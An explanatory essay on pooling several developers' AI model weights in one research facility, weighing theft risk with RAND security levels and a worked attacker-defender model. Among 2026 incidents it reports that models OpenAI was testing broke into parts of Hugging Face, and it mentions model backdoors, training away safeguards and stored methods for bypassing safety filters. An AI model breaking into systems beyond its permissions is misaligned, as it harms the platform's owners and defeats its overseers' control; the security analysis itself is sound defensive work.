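# Pooling several AI developers' model weights in one facility and the risk of theft

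## What pooling model weights means and how weights are stolen

Pooling model weights is a proposal for giving outside researchers deeper access to commercial AI. Several companies that train frontier models (the most capable models of their time) would each deposit a copy of their weights with one neutral organisation, and approved researchers would study the models there. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They set how strongly each node in a neural network affects others, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so customers can send prompts and receive answers but never hold the file.

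As of December 2026, no neutral organisation is publicly known to hold the closed weights of several developers for outside research. The main worry about creating one is theft. A facility holding several leading models might attract attackers who wouldn't target any one developer, though it might also be able to afford a defence too expensive for a single developer.

### Why a copy is enough

Frontier models are expensive to train but cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run the model on and the architecture, meaning the design of the network. Many employees know the architecture,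 and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

A stolen copy can do nearly everything the original can, but it becomes outdated because the thief does not get the developer's staff, training data or next model. The thief can also make it do things the original's safeguards block, since many of those safeguards are in the weights and anyone who holds the file can train them away. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that a thief faces none of the legal or commercial pressures that push developers towards caution. If the thief is a rival state, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that the victim's country could lose years of technological lead.

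Copying a file also leaves the original in place and working, so the developer learns of the theft only if somebody notices unusual traffic or the copy turns up elsewhere. RAND found the size of frontier models somewhat reassuring, since terabytes are slow and conspicuous to move. Size is less reassuring now that Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) have shown, in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, that a thief can compress weights heavily before sneaking them out of a data centre.

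The owner also cannot recall stolen weights. If the weights circulate publicly, hosting sites can delete their copies, but anyone who has already downloaded the file keeps it. Bengio and colleagues make this point about models released on purpose. A spy agency would presumably not post its copy, so there would be nothing to take down.

Distillation, which news reports often also call theft, means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. It yields an imitation of the model, not its weights, and an attacker can do it through ordinary customer accounts whether or not a shared host exists. In September 2026 three US agencies said that six firms based in China had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

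### What outside researchers lack

Most outside evaluators can only send a model prompts and read its outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) calls this black-box access and describes it as typical. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three levels of access, to give developers and evaluators shared terms for negotiating it.

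AL1 is black-box access with minimal information about the model. AL2, or grey-box access, adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. AL3, or white-box access, lets evaluators read and change the activations (the intermediate values a model computes while processing an input), see the gradients (which show how changing each weight would change the output), and retrain the model towards any objective they choose. At AL3, the developer also gives evaluators a detailed account of the training data and its full internal test reports.

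Evaluators may need more than AL1 access because prompts sample only a tiny part of what a model might do. A model can have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, and an evaluator may never try that input. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods are unreliable at finding backdoors, and that attacks on a model's internals have uncovered dangerous capabilities that prompting missed. Evaluators can also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

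Outsiders may also have no access to the models that matter most. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* reported that in late June 2026 the strongest internal models were not for sale and almost no outside safety group could use them. A reply to the post distinguishes using a model to speed up one's work from studying the model itself, and fine-tuning and access to internals matter most for studying it.

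However, a developer can give researchers white-box access without handing over the weights, by keeping them on its own servers and letting researchers read activations through an interface. A host is only one way to provide AL3, so the value of AL3 alone doesn't justify using one.

### What a shared host would hold and do

A shared host would be one organisation that holds several developers' closed weights at one facility. Each developer would keep its own copy to serve customers, so the host's copy would be an additional one. The host would run the models on its own machines, vet researchers, give each the tools for an agreed level of access, log what they did and check what they took away. The researchers would probably work in something like the sandboxes that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends, which are isolated environments where researchers can use a model without access to the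 raw weights.

Developers would have to deposit more than the models they sell. Researchers who want to know what a model can do often ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. They may also want snapshots from different stages of training, and the safety filters as separate programs to test. The facility would also store the researchers' findings, including working methods for getting past those filters. Some of this material would therefore be more dangerous if stolen than the released model.

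Existing arrangements only partly resemble a pooled facility. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, but assessing a model is not the same as storing its weights. Cloud companies run several developers' closed models for paying customers, but as the developers' commercial partners, not as neutral research hosts. Some developers may have deposited weights somewhere confidentially, since evaluators do not always disclose their access. A METR employee commented under the forum post that METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had said nothing publicly about its access beyond the evaluations it had published.

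### How attackers reach weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal a developer's weights. Attackers have already used most of them against real systems of some sort. RAND sorts them into nine categories, but they can be grouped more coarsely into five kinds, plus two that use only queries to the model.

| Kind of route | Number of RAND's routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 4 | Tricking staff into revealing passwords; cracking passwords; turning a minor account into a powerful one |
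| Software flaws and misconfiguration | 13 | Unpatched programs; flaws unknown to the vendor; weak encryption; a less secure copy left somewhere |
| Insiders | 5 | Bribery; extortion; planting a job candidate |
| Suppliers | 4 | Tampered equipment or code; vendors who hold sensitive information |
| Physical entry and eavesdropping | 10 | Break-ins; planted devices; picking up signals that equipment gives off |
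| Queries to the model | 2 | Distillation; reconstructing a model from its outputs |

Few of these methods require a spy agency. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. The breach of LastPass, a password storage company, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

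Hurel and colleagues describe a case closer to the worry about pooling. In August 2025, attackers stole the login tokens of Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce, and used the tokens to extract large volumes of those records. One compromised supplier exposed many of its clients. The equivalent for a shared host would be a correlated loss, in which attackers steal several developers' weights in a single break-in.

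Most of the routes are single steps in an attack, and a real theft would combine several. They are also largely independent, so money spent on software security does not stop a bribed technician. Of the 38 routes, the most relevant to a deposit is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". RAND warns that weights remain open to theft if a less secure copy exists anywhere, however good the other defences are, and recommends that developers gather their copies into a small number of closely monitored systems. A deposit adds a copy outside the developer's control, which may be less secure than the developer's own copies, depending on the host.

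RAND rates the strength of a defence on a scale from SL1 to SL5, and defines each level by the attacker it should stop.

| Security level | Attacks it should stop | Who might carry them out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a low-priority attempt |
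| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacking groups; industrial spies; disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same top states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

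RAND uses weaker wording for SL5, the highest level, requiring only that one could plausibly claim a system meets it. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach that level. The levels cover insiders only from SL3 up. Since a host's business is to let outsiders in, this suggests that SL3 is the lowest level worth discussing for a host.

A security level also rates a site's defences without accounting for how often the site is attacked. RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation using a given route would succeed, and RAND notes that the overall chance of success rises with the number of attempts. Two sites at the same level can therefore face quite different risks if one is a more tempting target.

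### Weights that have already escaped

The two best-known leaks of model weights both began with outsiders who had legitimate copies. In February 2023 Meta gave its new language model, LLaMA, to approved outside researchers. The complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure and attribute it to weak protection, because Meta had sent out the model without restricting access to the underlying files.

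The other case is "Miqu", a model by the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and attributed it to an employee of an early-access customer. RAND cites press reports of both episodes and counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, "and arguably two".

Meta and Mistral had both sent their weights to other organisations before the leaks, so nobody had to break into either company. Once the weights were shared, their security depended on the least careful person who held a copy. A shared host would not send out files, so it should prevent this kind of leak. These cases provide little evidence of how well it would resist a determined intruder.

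Neither leak was a theft from a developer's own systems. On that narrower question, Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, and none is publicly known from 2026 either. There was no shortage of other incidents in 2026:

- In March Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code Leak* (2026).
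- In May a group called TeamPCP took 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral, which said that its core systems were unaffected. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) does not mention weights.
- In July models that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts many organisations' models, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

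The lack of publicly known weight thefts offers little reassurance, because a theft could easily stay secret. An intruder got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023, and the company told its staff and board that April but not the public, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose five thefts of weights had taken place and each had a one in ten chance of coming to light. There would still be a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that none had become public. The public record therefore cannot provide a base rate for theft from developers, and there is no record at all for shared hosts.

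### Compared with what?

Whether a shared host makes theft more likely depends on what would happen without it, and there are three realistic alternatives.

If developers deposited nothing, their weights would stay at their own sites and outsiders could only prompt the models. Compared with that, depositing weights with a host almost inevitably increases a developer's risk of theft, because every way into the developer's own systems remains and the added copy creates new ones. The exception would be a deposit that also changed the developer's own systems, for instance by requiring tighter security there. The developer bears the extra risk, while much of the benefit goes to researchers and the public.

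Developers might instead give each evaluator a separate copy of their weights, as Meta did with LLaMA. With five developers and six evaluators, that would mean 30 copies at six sites, each site with its own staff, suppliers and passwords. A single host would hold five copies at one site. This could well lower the chance that any weights escape, but more would be lost if somebody did get in. The comparison overstates the benefit of pooling if developers would not otherwise hand out copies, and the prevalence of black-box access suggests that developers of closed models mostly would not.

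The remaining alternative is structured access, which *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) explores. Researchers work through a special interface or at the developer's offices, and the weights never leave the developer. Charnock and colleagues think that this reduces the danger of white-box access. Some danger remains, because activations and gradients can help a dishonest researcher reconstruct parts of a model, and the interface gives attackers another way into the developer's systems. But structured access creates no extra copy of the weights, so it is the hardest of the three alternatives for a host to beat on security against theft.

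A host would have to offer other benefits. A developer that runs the interface can watch what researchers test, slow them down, or withdraw an old model before anyone has repeated the experiment. A host with its own copy of the weights could keep models available for years and run the same test on several developers' models under identical conditions. Secure enclaves, which keep data encrypted even from the machine's operator, might give researchers some of that independence while the developer keeps control of its weights.

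## The two opposing arguments and a worked calculation

The closest published debate about pooling and theft concerns a larger proposal to merge the West's leading AI companies into one project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work). Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) covers several effects of such a merger, including how it would affect the theft of weights. It describes itself as a rough research note and its conclusions as uncertain.

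### Fewer targets against a richer one

Other things being equal, Forethought expects a merged project to be better defended than several separate ones. It would have a smaller attack surface, meaning the people, machines, software and buildings through which an attacker could get in, because there would be fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more to spend on security than any of the separate projects, and its ties to the US government would bring it the best protection the state can offer.

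Other things may not be equal, because a single project could provoke more serious attacks and provoke them earlier, leaving less time to build defences. Separate projects would not necessarily have weak security, since the government could protect all of them or require them to protect themselves, and research could make strong protection cheaper.

Merging doesn't always shrink the attack surface either. Some parts of it, such as security systems, grow with the number of projects, but others, such as staff and buildings, grow with total size. In a comment on a forum copy of the note, one of its authors gave the example of three companies with 100 employees each. If the government merged them to beat China and funded the project heavily, it might employ 1,000 people instead of 300, and a spy could try to bribe or trick any of them.

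Forethought concludes that merging projects would make the weights harder to steal but give attackers a stronger motive, and that it isn't clear which effect is larger. It leans weakly against merging because of the danger of concentrated power, not the risk of theft.

The paper is a little more definite about who the thief would be. Stronger defences would stop more of the weaker groups, but China is among the most capable attackers, and a merged Western project would give it more reason to try. Merging is therefore more likely to keep the weights from criminals and smaller states than from China.

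### The objections in the comments

One commenter argued that Forethought should have compared projects at equal capability. A merged project would have more resources and so, at any given date, better models, which would be more tempting to steal. At equal capability, the motive to steal would be the same, and the merged project's better security would make theft less likely. If merging sped up AI progress, that would be a separate downside.

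An author accepted part of this, and the published note now uses "motivation" instead of "incentive" when describing attackers. But the author still thought that China would try harder to steal from a merged project, even if its models were no more capable than those of separate projects. If the US government put everything into one project, China might take that as a sign that AGI matters more than anything else and that the US means to dominate.

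Another commenter thought it was more useful to ask what an attack would cost and how much harm it would do than when it would happen. Stealing an early model might not matter much if the model is not yet dangerous. The author replied that early attacks cut into the time to build defences, which might then not be ready before the models become dangerous. The same commenter doubted the point about China, since stronger security raises China's costs too. The author agreed, but expected a given increase in difficulty to discourage China less than it would weaker attackers.

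The objection about equal capability is stronger for a shared host than for a merged project. A host would train nothing, so its budget would not produce better models to steal. A research facility is also a much weaker signal of national ambition than a state AGI project. The number of models in one place would still attract attackers.

The argument that pooling improves defence is weaker for a host than for a merged project. A host adds a new site while leaving every developer's own site open, whereas a merged project replaces the separate projects and closes their sites. A host also would not automatically inherit the developers' security budgets, as a merged project would. Even a merged project would not necessarily be well secured. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether to centralise, but warns that an insufficiently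 secure project could damage national security more than the status quo does.

### A contest between attacker and defender

Neither side in the comments estimated how likely theft would be. A simple calculation can show which assumptions most affect the result, although all of its numbers are invented.

Suppose a site's owner spends d on defence and an attacker spends a on trying to steal the weights. The attacker succeeds with probability a/(a + d), so equal spending gives even odds. The stolen weights are worth V to the attacker, in the same units as the spending. The attacker pays a whether or not the attack works, so the expected profit is V × a/(a + d) − a.

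The attacker adds effort until the last unit spent brings in just one unit of expected prize. That happens when V × d/(a + d)² = 1, which gives a = √(Vd) − d. Substituting this into a/(a + d) gives the chance of theft:

p = 1 − √(d/V)

If d is at least as large as V, even the first unit of effort costs more than it brings in, so the attacker does not attempt the theft.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, derive a formula of the same shape for a race in which an attacker and a defender both search an AI system for a flaw. They point out that better defence can at first make the attacker work harder. The same happens here until d reaches a quarter of V. If a site with a prize of 100 raises its defence from 10 to 25, the attacker's spending rises from about 22 to 25, but the chance of theft falls from 0.68 to 0.50. Improving security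 may therefore make a site safer even if it draws heavier attacks.

Their defender can make an attack less worthwhile by repairing the system quickly after a break-in, which cuts short the attacker's use of the flaw. An owner of weights lacks this option, because repairs do nothing about weights that a thief has already copied.

### Moving everything to one site

In this example, three developers each hold weights worth 100 to the attacker and spend 25 on defence. Each has a 0.50 chance of losing its weights. If a theft would cost a developer 100, and the developer knows how the attacker will respond, spending 25 minimises the sum of its defence costs and expected losses.

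Suppose the developers close their own stores, move all the weights to one site and combine their budgets. The prize is now 300 and the defence is 75. The chance of theft is still 0.50, because the formula depends only on the ratio of d to V. The expected number of stolen models is also still 1.5.

Pooling changes how often the losses happen together. With separate sites, the chance that all three developers lose their weights is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the chance that at least one does is 0.875. With one site, both chances are 0.5. Pooling therefore makes it four times as likely that all three lose their weights, and also four times as likely that none do.

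Which of these matters more depends on the harm. If a single stolen model would give terrorists most of what they want, the chance that any model is stolen matters more, and moving to one site lowers that chance. If the fear is a rival state acquiring everything a country's AI industry has built, the chance of losing all three matters more, and moving to one site raises it. *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) analyses the same distinction. A "series" system fails if any component is lost, while in a "parallel" system the attacker has to defeat every component. Adding components to a series system helps the attacker, who can choose the easiest one while the defender has to protect them all.

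The model has so far treated the developers as equally careful, which they are not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Suppose the same total of 75 is split into 49, 25 and 1. The chances of theft at the separate sites are then 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90. At the combined site all three developers face a 0.50 chance, which is worse for the most careful developer and much better for the least careful. A developer with strong security would have reason to refuse unless the others paid more or the combined site were much better defended.

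### Whether rival models are substitutes

The prize is 300 only if three models are worth three times as much as one. But competing models can do many of the same things, so a thief who has one may not gain much from the others. If the whole collection is worth only 150, the chance of theft at the combined site falls to 1 − √(75/150), or 0.29.

Comparing that figure with 0.50 slightly favors the combined site, because substitution also makes separate sites less attractive to attackers. If the first stolen model is worth 100 and each further one adds 25, an attacker who targets all three sites at once spends about 13 on each, and the chance of theft at each falls to 0.34. The combined site is still a little safer for any one developer, but the chance of losing all three models is 0.29 there and only 0.04 at separate sites.

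It is hard to know how far thieves would treat different developers' models as substitutes. Six Chinese companies distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which is weak evidence that the models are not full substitutes, since the companies would have had less reason to target four developers if any one model would do. But some of the companies may have copied only one developer, and distillation takes far fewer resources than a break-in, so it shows little about how much a thief would spend to get a second set of weights.

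A research facility could also be worth more than the sum of its models, because it might hold helpful-only versions and a library of working methods for getting past safety filters. If those raised the prize from 300 to 400, the chance of theft at a site with a defence of 75 would be 0.57.

Substitution matters most if the developers can choose a new budget for the combined site. The attacker's prize is 150, but the developers would still lose 100 each, or 300 in total. Their cheapest option is then to spend 150 on defence, which makes the attacker give up. The separate sites cost about 177 in total, with 75 for defence and 102 in expected losses. Majumdar and Chavan likewise find that complete deterrence is worth buying only when the defender's possible loss is large enough relative to the attacker's gain. In this model, the loss has to be at least twice the attacker's gain.

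The model can also reproduce Forethought's point about weaker thieves. Suppose a criminal gang has to pay twice as much as a state for the same effort. The gang succeeds with probability 0.29 against a separate developer with a prize of 100, but doesn't try against a combined site with a prize of 150 and a defence of 75. A state that values the collection at the full 300 still succeeds half the time.

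### Adding a host's copy

Developers that used a shared host would still need their own stores of weights. Suppose the host spends 30 defending copies worth 150. Its chance of a break-in is 1 − √(30/150), or 0.55. A developer's weights stay secret only if neither its own site nor the host is broken into, and the chance of that is 0.50 × 0.45, or about 0.22. The chance that its weights are stolen therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.78.

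Giving copies to evaluators is worse. If each developer gives its weights to two evaluators, and each evaluator spends 10 on defending a prize of 100, then each evaluator's site fails with probability 0.68. The developer's weights are now at three sites, its own and the two evaluators', and the probability that at least one of them fails is 0.95.

| Arrangement | A given developer loses its weights | At least one developer does | All three do |
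|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate sites, no deposit | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Everything moves to one site, prize 300 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everything moves to one site, prize 150 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Developers keep originals, host holds copies | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Developers keep originals, two evaluators each hold a copy | 0.95 | more than 0.99 | 0.86 |

The host does better than scattered copies in every column, including correlated loss, and it costs half as much as the six evaluator sites, which cost 60 in total. With a budget of 60, the host would reduce each developer's exposure to 0.68. But the host does worse in every column than no deposit at all.

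More spending by the host narrows that gap. A developer's exposure would be 0.65 if the host spent 75 and 0.55 if it spent about 122. The gap would close only at 150, when the attacker gives up and the host adds nothing to the risk. Developers could also close the gap by strengthening their own defences. If the host spent 122, each developer would need to raise its defence from 25 to about 31 to bring its exposure back to 0.50. This is the exception in which a deposit comes with tighter security at the developer's own site.

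*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a defender who has to hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. With many fronts, the defender ends up with nothing even if it has an advantage on each, and it sometimes surrenders without making any effort. A developer whose weights are in many places is in the same position, and might reasonably doubt that excellent security at its own site is worth paying for when a careless evaluator has the same file.

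Much of the theory about defending several sites concerns sabotage, and its advice on copies doesn't apply to theft. *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) compares spending on spare components with spending on protecting existing ones. Spares help when an attacker wants to destroy something, because the system can keep running on whatever survives. A spare copy of the weights would help a developer whose data centre burned down, but it would also give a thief, who needs only one copy, another place to steal from.

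### Who pays for the defence

The combined site's budget of 75 assumes that all three developers keep paying, but they might not. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian considers systems whose safety depends on everyone's total effort. Unless something forces the participants to contribute, the one with the most to gain relative to its costs makes all the effort and the rest contribute nothing. Each participant ignores the benefit to the others, so the total effort is too small.

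In the model, a developer that stands to lose 100 and cares only about its own loss would want the combined site to have a defence of about 8. Once the site has that much, none of the three gains by adding more. The chance of theft is then 0.83, far above the 0.50 that each developer faced alone. Even with a prize of 150, voluntary payments would reach only about 17 and the chance of theft would be 0.67. Sharing one well-protected building saves money because much of its cost is fixed. The developers can therefore get that saving only if they sign up to binding fees.

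Liability could have the same effect. Varian shows that under total effort, the party that can prevent a failure most cheaply should bear the losses it causes to others. At a shared facility, that party would be the host. A host that had to pay the developers' full loss of 300 after a theft would spend 150 and keep the attacker away, whereas one that stood to lose only 134 would spend 30. A research non-profit could hardly pay damages on the scale of a frontier model's value, though, so insurance or a government guarantee would have to back its liability.

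Some of the host's safety would depend on its least careful participant instead, since one researcher's stolen login may be enough for a theft. Varian calls this the weakest-link case. The participant with the least to gain from being careful, relative to the effort it takes, then sets the level of safety. That level tends to fall as more people join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds being careful burdensome. Making everyone pay for every failure does not fix this. Varian's solution is a standard of care, with liability only for those who fall short of it. For a host, that would mean fixed security rules for every researcher and developer with access, and penalties for breaking them.

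The 30 spent on the host's defence might also do more good elsewhere. If it were split among the three developers, each would have 35 to spend and face a 0.41 chance of theft. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) distinguishes spending that protects a single site from spending that can protect all sites at once, such as on intelligence and border defence. If the 30 bought shared protection, such as warnings about attackers' methods, and added its full value to each developer's defence, the chance of theft at each would fall to 0.26. This supports Forethought's point that separate projects can get stronger protection without merging. But spending the money this way would not give outside researchers access, which is the purpose of having a host.

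### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The calculation treats break-ins at different sites as independent. But developers buy from the same suppliers and run much of the same software, so one unknown flaw could expose several sites at once. If their defences always failed together, the chance of losing all three models from separate sites would be 0.50, the same as from a single site. The true figure for separate sites is presumably between 0.125 and 0.50.

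Independence also means that a break-in at the host gives the attacker no route into the developers' own systems. A host could receive weights by courier and have no permanent link to the developers. Goyal and Vigier (2014), in *Attack, defence and contagion in networks*, study attacks that can spread between connected sites. They find that a star-shaped network with all the defence at its centre is the best design in a wide range of circumstances. This seems to favour a strong central host, but a star makes sense when the sites need to be connected, and here they may not need to be.

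Separate compartments inside the host would reduce correlated loss. *Individual versus overarching protection against strategic attacks* (2012) models sites that have both an outer wall and individual protection for each item behind it. Suppose the combined site's outer wall fails half the time, and each of the three developers' compartments then has an independent, even chance of holding. The chance of losing all three models drops from 0.50 to about 0.06. These odds are assumed, and in practice the compartments would use money that could have gone to the wall. They would also do little against a corrupt administrator with the keys to all of them.

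A bigger uncertainty is how strongly the result of an attack depends on who spends more. The formula a/(a + d) makes the chance of success proportional to the attacker's share of the spending. Hausken uses a more general version that raises both amounts to a power m. When m is above 1, the side that spends more gets a disproportionate advantage, which Hausken considers often realistic because of economies of scale. With m = 2, the chance of theft rises from 0.50 to 0.72 both for a separate developer and for the combined site with a prize of 300. But if the combined site has a prize of 150 and a defence of 75, the attacker can no longer expect a profit, and slightly more defence would end the attacks completely.

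Concentration may itself change m. Hausken associates low values with dispersed targets and high values with concentrated ones, where contests tend to be winner-takes-all. *Efficiency of Even Separation of Parallel Elements with Variable Contest Intensity* (Hausken and Levitin, 2008) analyses whether splitting up a system is worthwhile when separation can either raise or lower the intensity. If pooling raised m from 1 to 2, a well-funded facility could become almost immune to theft, while a mediocre one could become much easier to steal from than the developers it served.

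The exposure of 0.78 also does not account for models already stolen. A thief who has taken a developer's weights from the host has no use for another copy, and one who can still try the developers after failing at the host has less reason to put effort into attacking the host. Suppose the attacker tries the host first, moves on to the developers only if that fails, and treats their models as partial substitutes throughout. The chance of a break-in at the host then falls from 0.55 to 0.48, and each developer's exposure is 0.66. This is still nearly double the 0.34 it would have been without the added copy at the host.

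These figures assume a single attacker who knows the defences and spends exactly the profitable amount. A second, equally capable attacker acting independently would raise a separate developer's risk from 0.50 to 0.75. Real attackers may also match their effort to the prize less closely than the formula requires, and the record of thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges can help to check this.

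## RAND's security levels and the cost of one highly protected site

The case for pooling assumes that a larger budget buys better protection. Whether it does depends on the measures that protection requires. For each security level, RAND's 2024 report describes a benchmark site with the minimum measures its experts thought would stop the attackers defined for that level. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

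### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 demand

Each level adds to the measures of the levels below it. At SL3, the developer tries to make sure that nobody, including its own researchers, can simply copy the file. People work with the weights through an interface, and RAND suggests three kinds:

- Users can call only a few functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns text.
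- Researchers can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but very little data can leave it, for example less than 1% of the weights' size per year.
- Engineers work freely with the weights on a computer that has no network connection, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

At SL4, the limit on outgoing data covers every connection and is enforced by hardware, such as a cable that is too slow to carry the weights out even if an intruder controls all the software. The weights sit in a physically separate setup that communicates with the outside only through specialised chips that cannot run arbitrary code. Where the technology is ready, the developer also keeps the weights encrypted during use, inside secure enclaves.

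At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network or inside tamper-proof modules that can run a model but cannot output its weights. RAND also wants more independent layers of defence at each level, each of which would hold if all the others failed.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Outgoing data | Under 1% of the weights' size a year, where users can run any code | About 5% a year over all connections | 50 GB a month from the isolated network |
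| Security team | 24 people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people | No separate figure |
| Staff checks | Screening every six months for people with access | A programme like the one for US nuclear weapons personnel | Bodyguards and counterintelligence support for key people |
| Physical protection | Two locked doors or checkpoints; hourly patrols | Guards and electronic systems on every route; no phones or laptops nearby | Armed guards; nobody works alone; roughly weekly inspection of every device |
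| Suppliers | As secure as the developer if they can reach sensitive material | Audited hardware and approved software only | In-house products or a few highly trusted providers |

RAND wrote that some of the work towards SL5 could take years, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers the measures that take longest to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. The draft assumes attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough against such attackers without government involvement.

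Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The US government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it runs its national laboratories. Nevo proposes starting with small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. These sites could also take in models that are found after training to need much stronger protection than their developers can give. A shared host would be closer to one of these pilots than to a full data centre, since it would need only enough machines for research.

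### Costs paid once and costs that grow

Some of these measures cost roughly the same whether a site holds one developer's models or five. The cost of others rises with every developer, model or visitor, and pooling the models doesn't reduce it.

| Measure | Paid mostly once per site | What makes the cost grow |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Shielded, windowless rooms with double-door entrances | Floor space for more machines |
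| Guards and alarms | Round-the-clock cover | More devices to inspect |
| Security team | A core team with experience of state hackers | Total staff, once it passes 480 |
| Computers | Power and cooling systems | Separate machines for each developer |
| Limits on outgoing data | Monitoring system | A separate limit for each model |
| Software and supplier checks | Expert reviewers | Each developer's software, chips and suppliers |
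| Vetting and escorts | The vetting programme | Every employee and visiting researcher |

The clearest saving from using one site is in security staff. For SL4, RAND calls for a team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience with state-level hackers. If six evaluators each held copies of the weights, they would need about 600 people, including at least 60 with that experience, while a single host would need only one team. Finding these experienced staff may be harder than finding the money. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already recruiting from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. A host would compete for the same people, and hiring them from its depositors would weaken security at the other sites that hold the weights.

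RAND's SL3 benchmark limits how much a shared site can save on computers, because it bars a developer from keeping weights on machines that it shares with other organisations. A host that followed this rule would need separate machines for each developer, and those machines would sit idle whenever nobody was studying that developer's models.

Models stored together still need separate limits on outgoing data. Suppose a host holds five models of 1 terabyte (1,000 GB) each and applies the SL4 limit of 5% to the whole collection. The limit would allow 250 GB out a year, and a thief could use all of it to steal a quarter of one model. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities, because many models consist of partly separate "experts". The host would therefore need a yearly limit of 50 GB for each model, and a way to stop data about one model from leaving under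 another's allowance.

The size of the saving also depends on the alternative. Suppose, using invented figures, that a site at a given security level costs 100, plus 20 for each developer whose models it holds. Five developers with a site each pay 600 in total. Merging those sites into one would cut the total to 200, but developers that deposit models with a shared host keep their own sites, so the host raises the total to 800. If six evaluators each built a site for all five developers' models, the total would be 1,800. If developers instead let researchers work at their existing sites, and a research room at each site cost another 20, it would be 700.

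The fixed costs of securing a site favour a shared host over many evaluators with their own copies. They favour it over structured access only if the developers' own sites fall short of the security level the research requires, because otherwise the developers have already paid for the guards and walls.

Other costs arise once for the whole industry. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can hide weights from the rest of the computer and resist physical tampering. Chip designers have to build in these features before they finalise a design, but every buyer can then use them. Developers and a host would both benefit, whether or not the developers pooled their weights.

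### RAND's advice on copies

Starting at SL2, RAND advises developers to gather all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems. This advice comes early because many other measures depend on it. A security team can't limit or log access to copies it doesn't know about. By SL3, researchers can no longer make extra copies for convenience, and a new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

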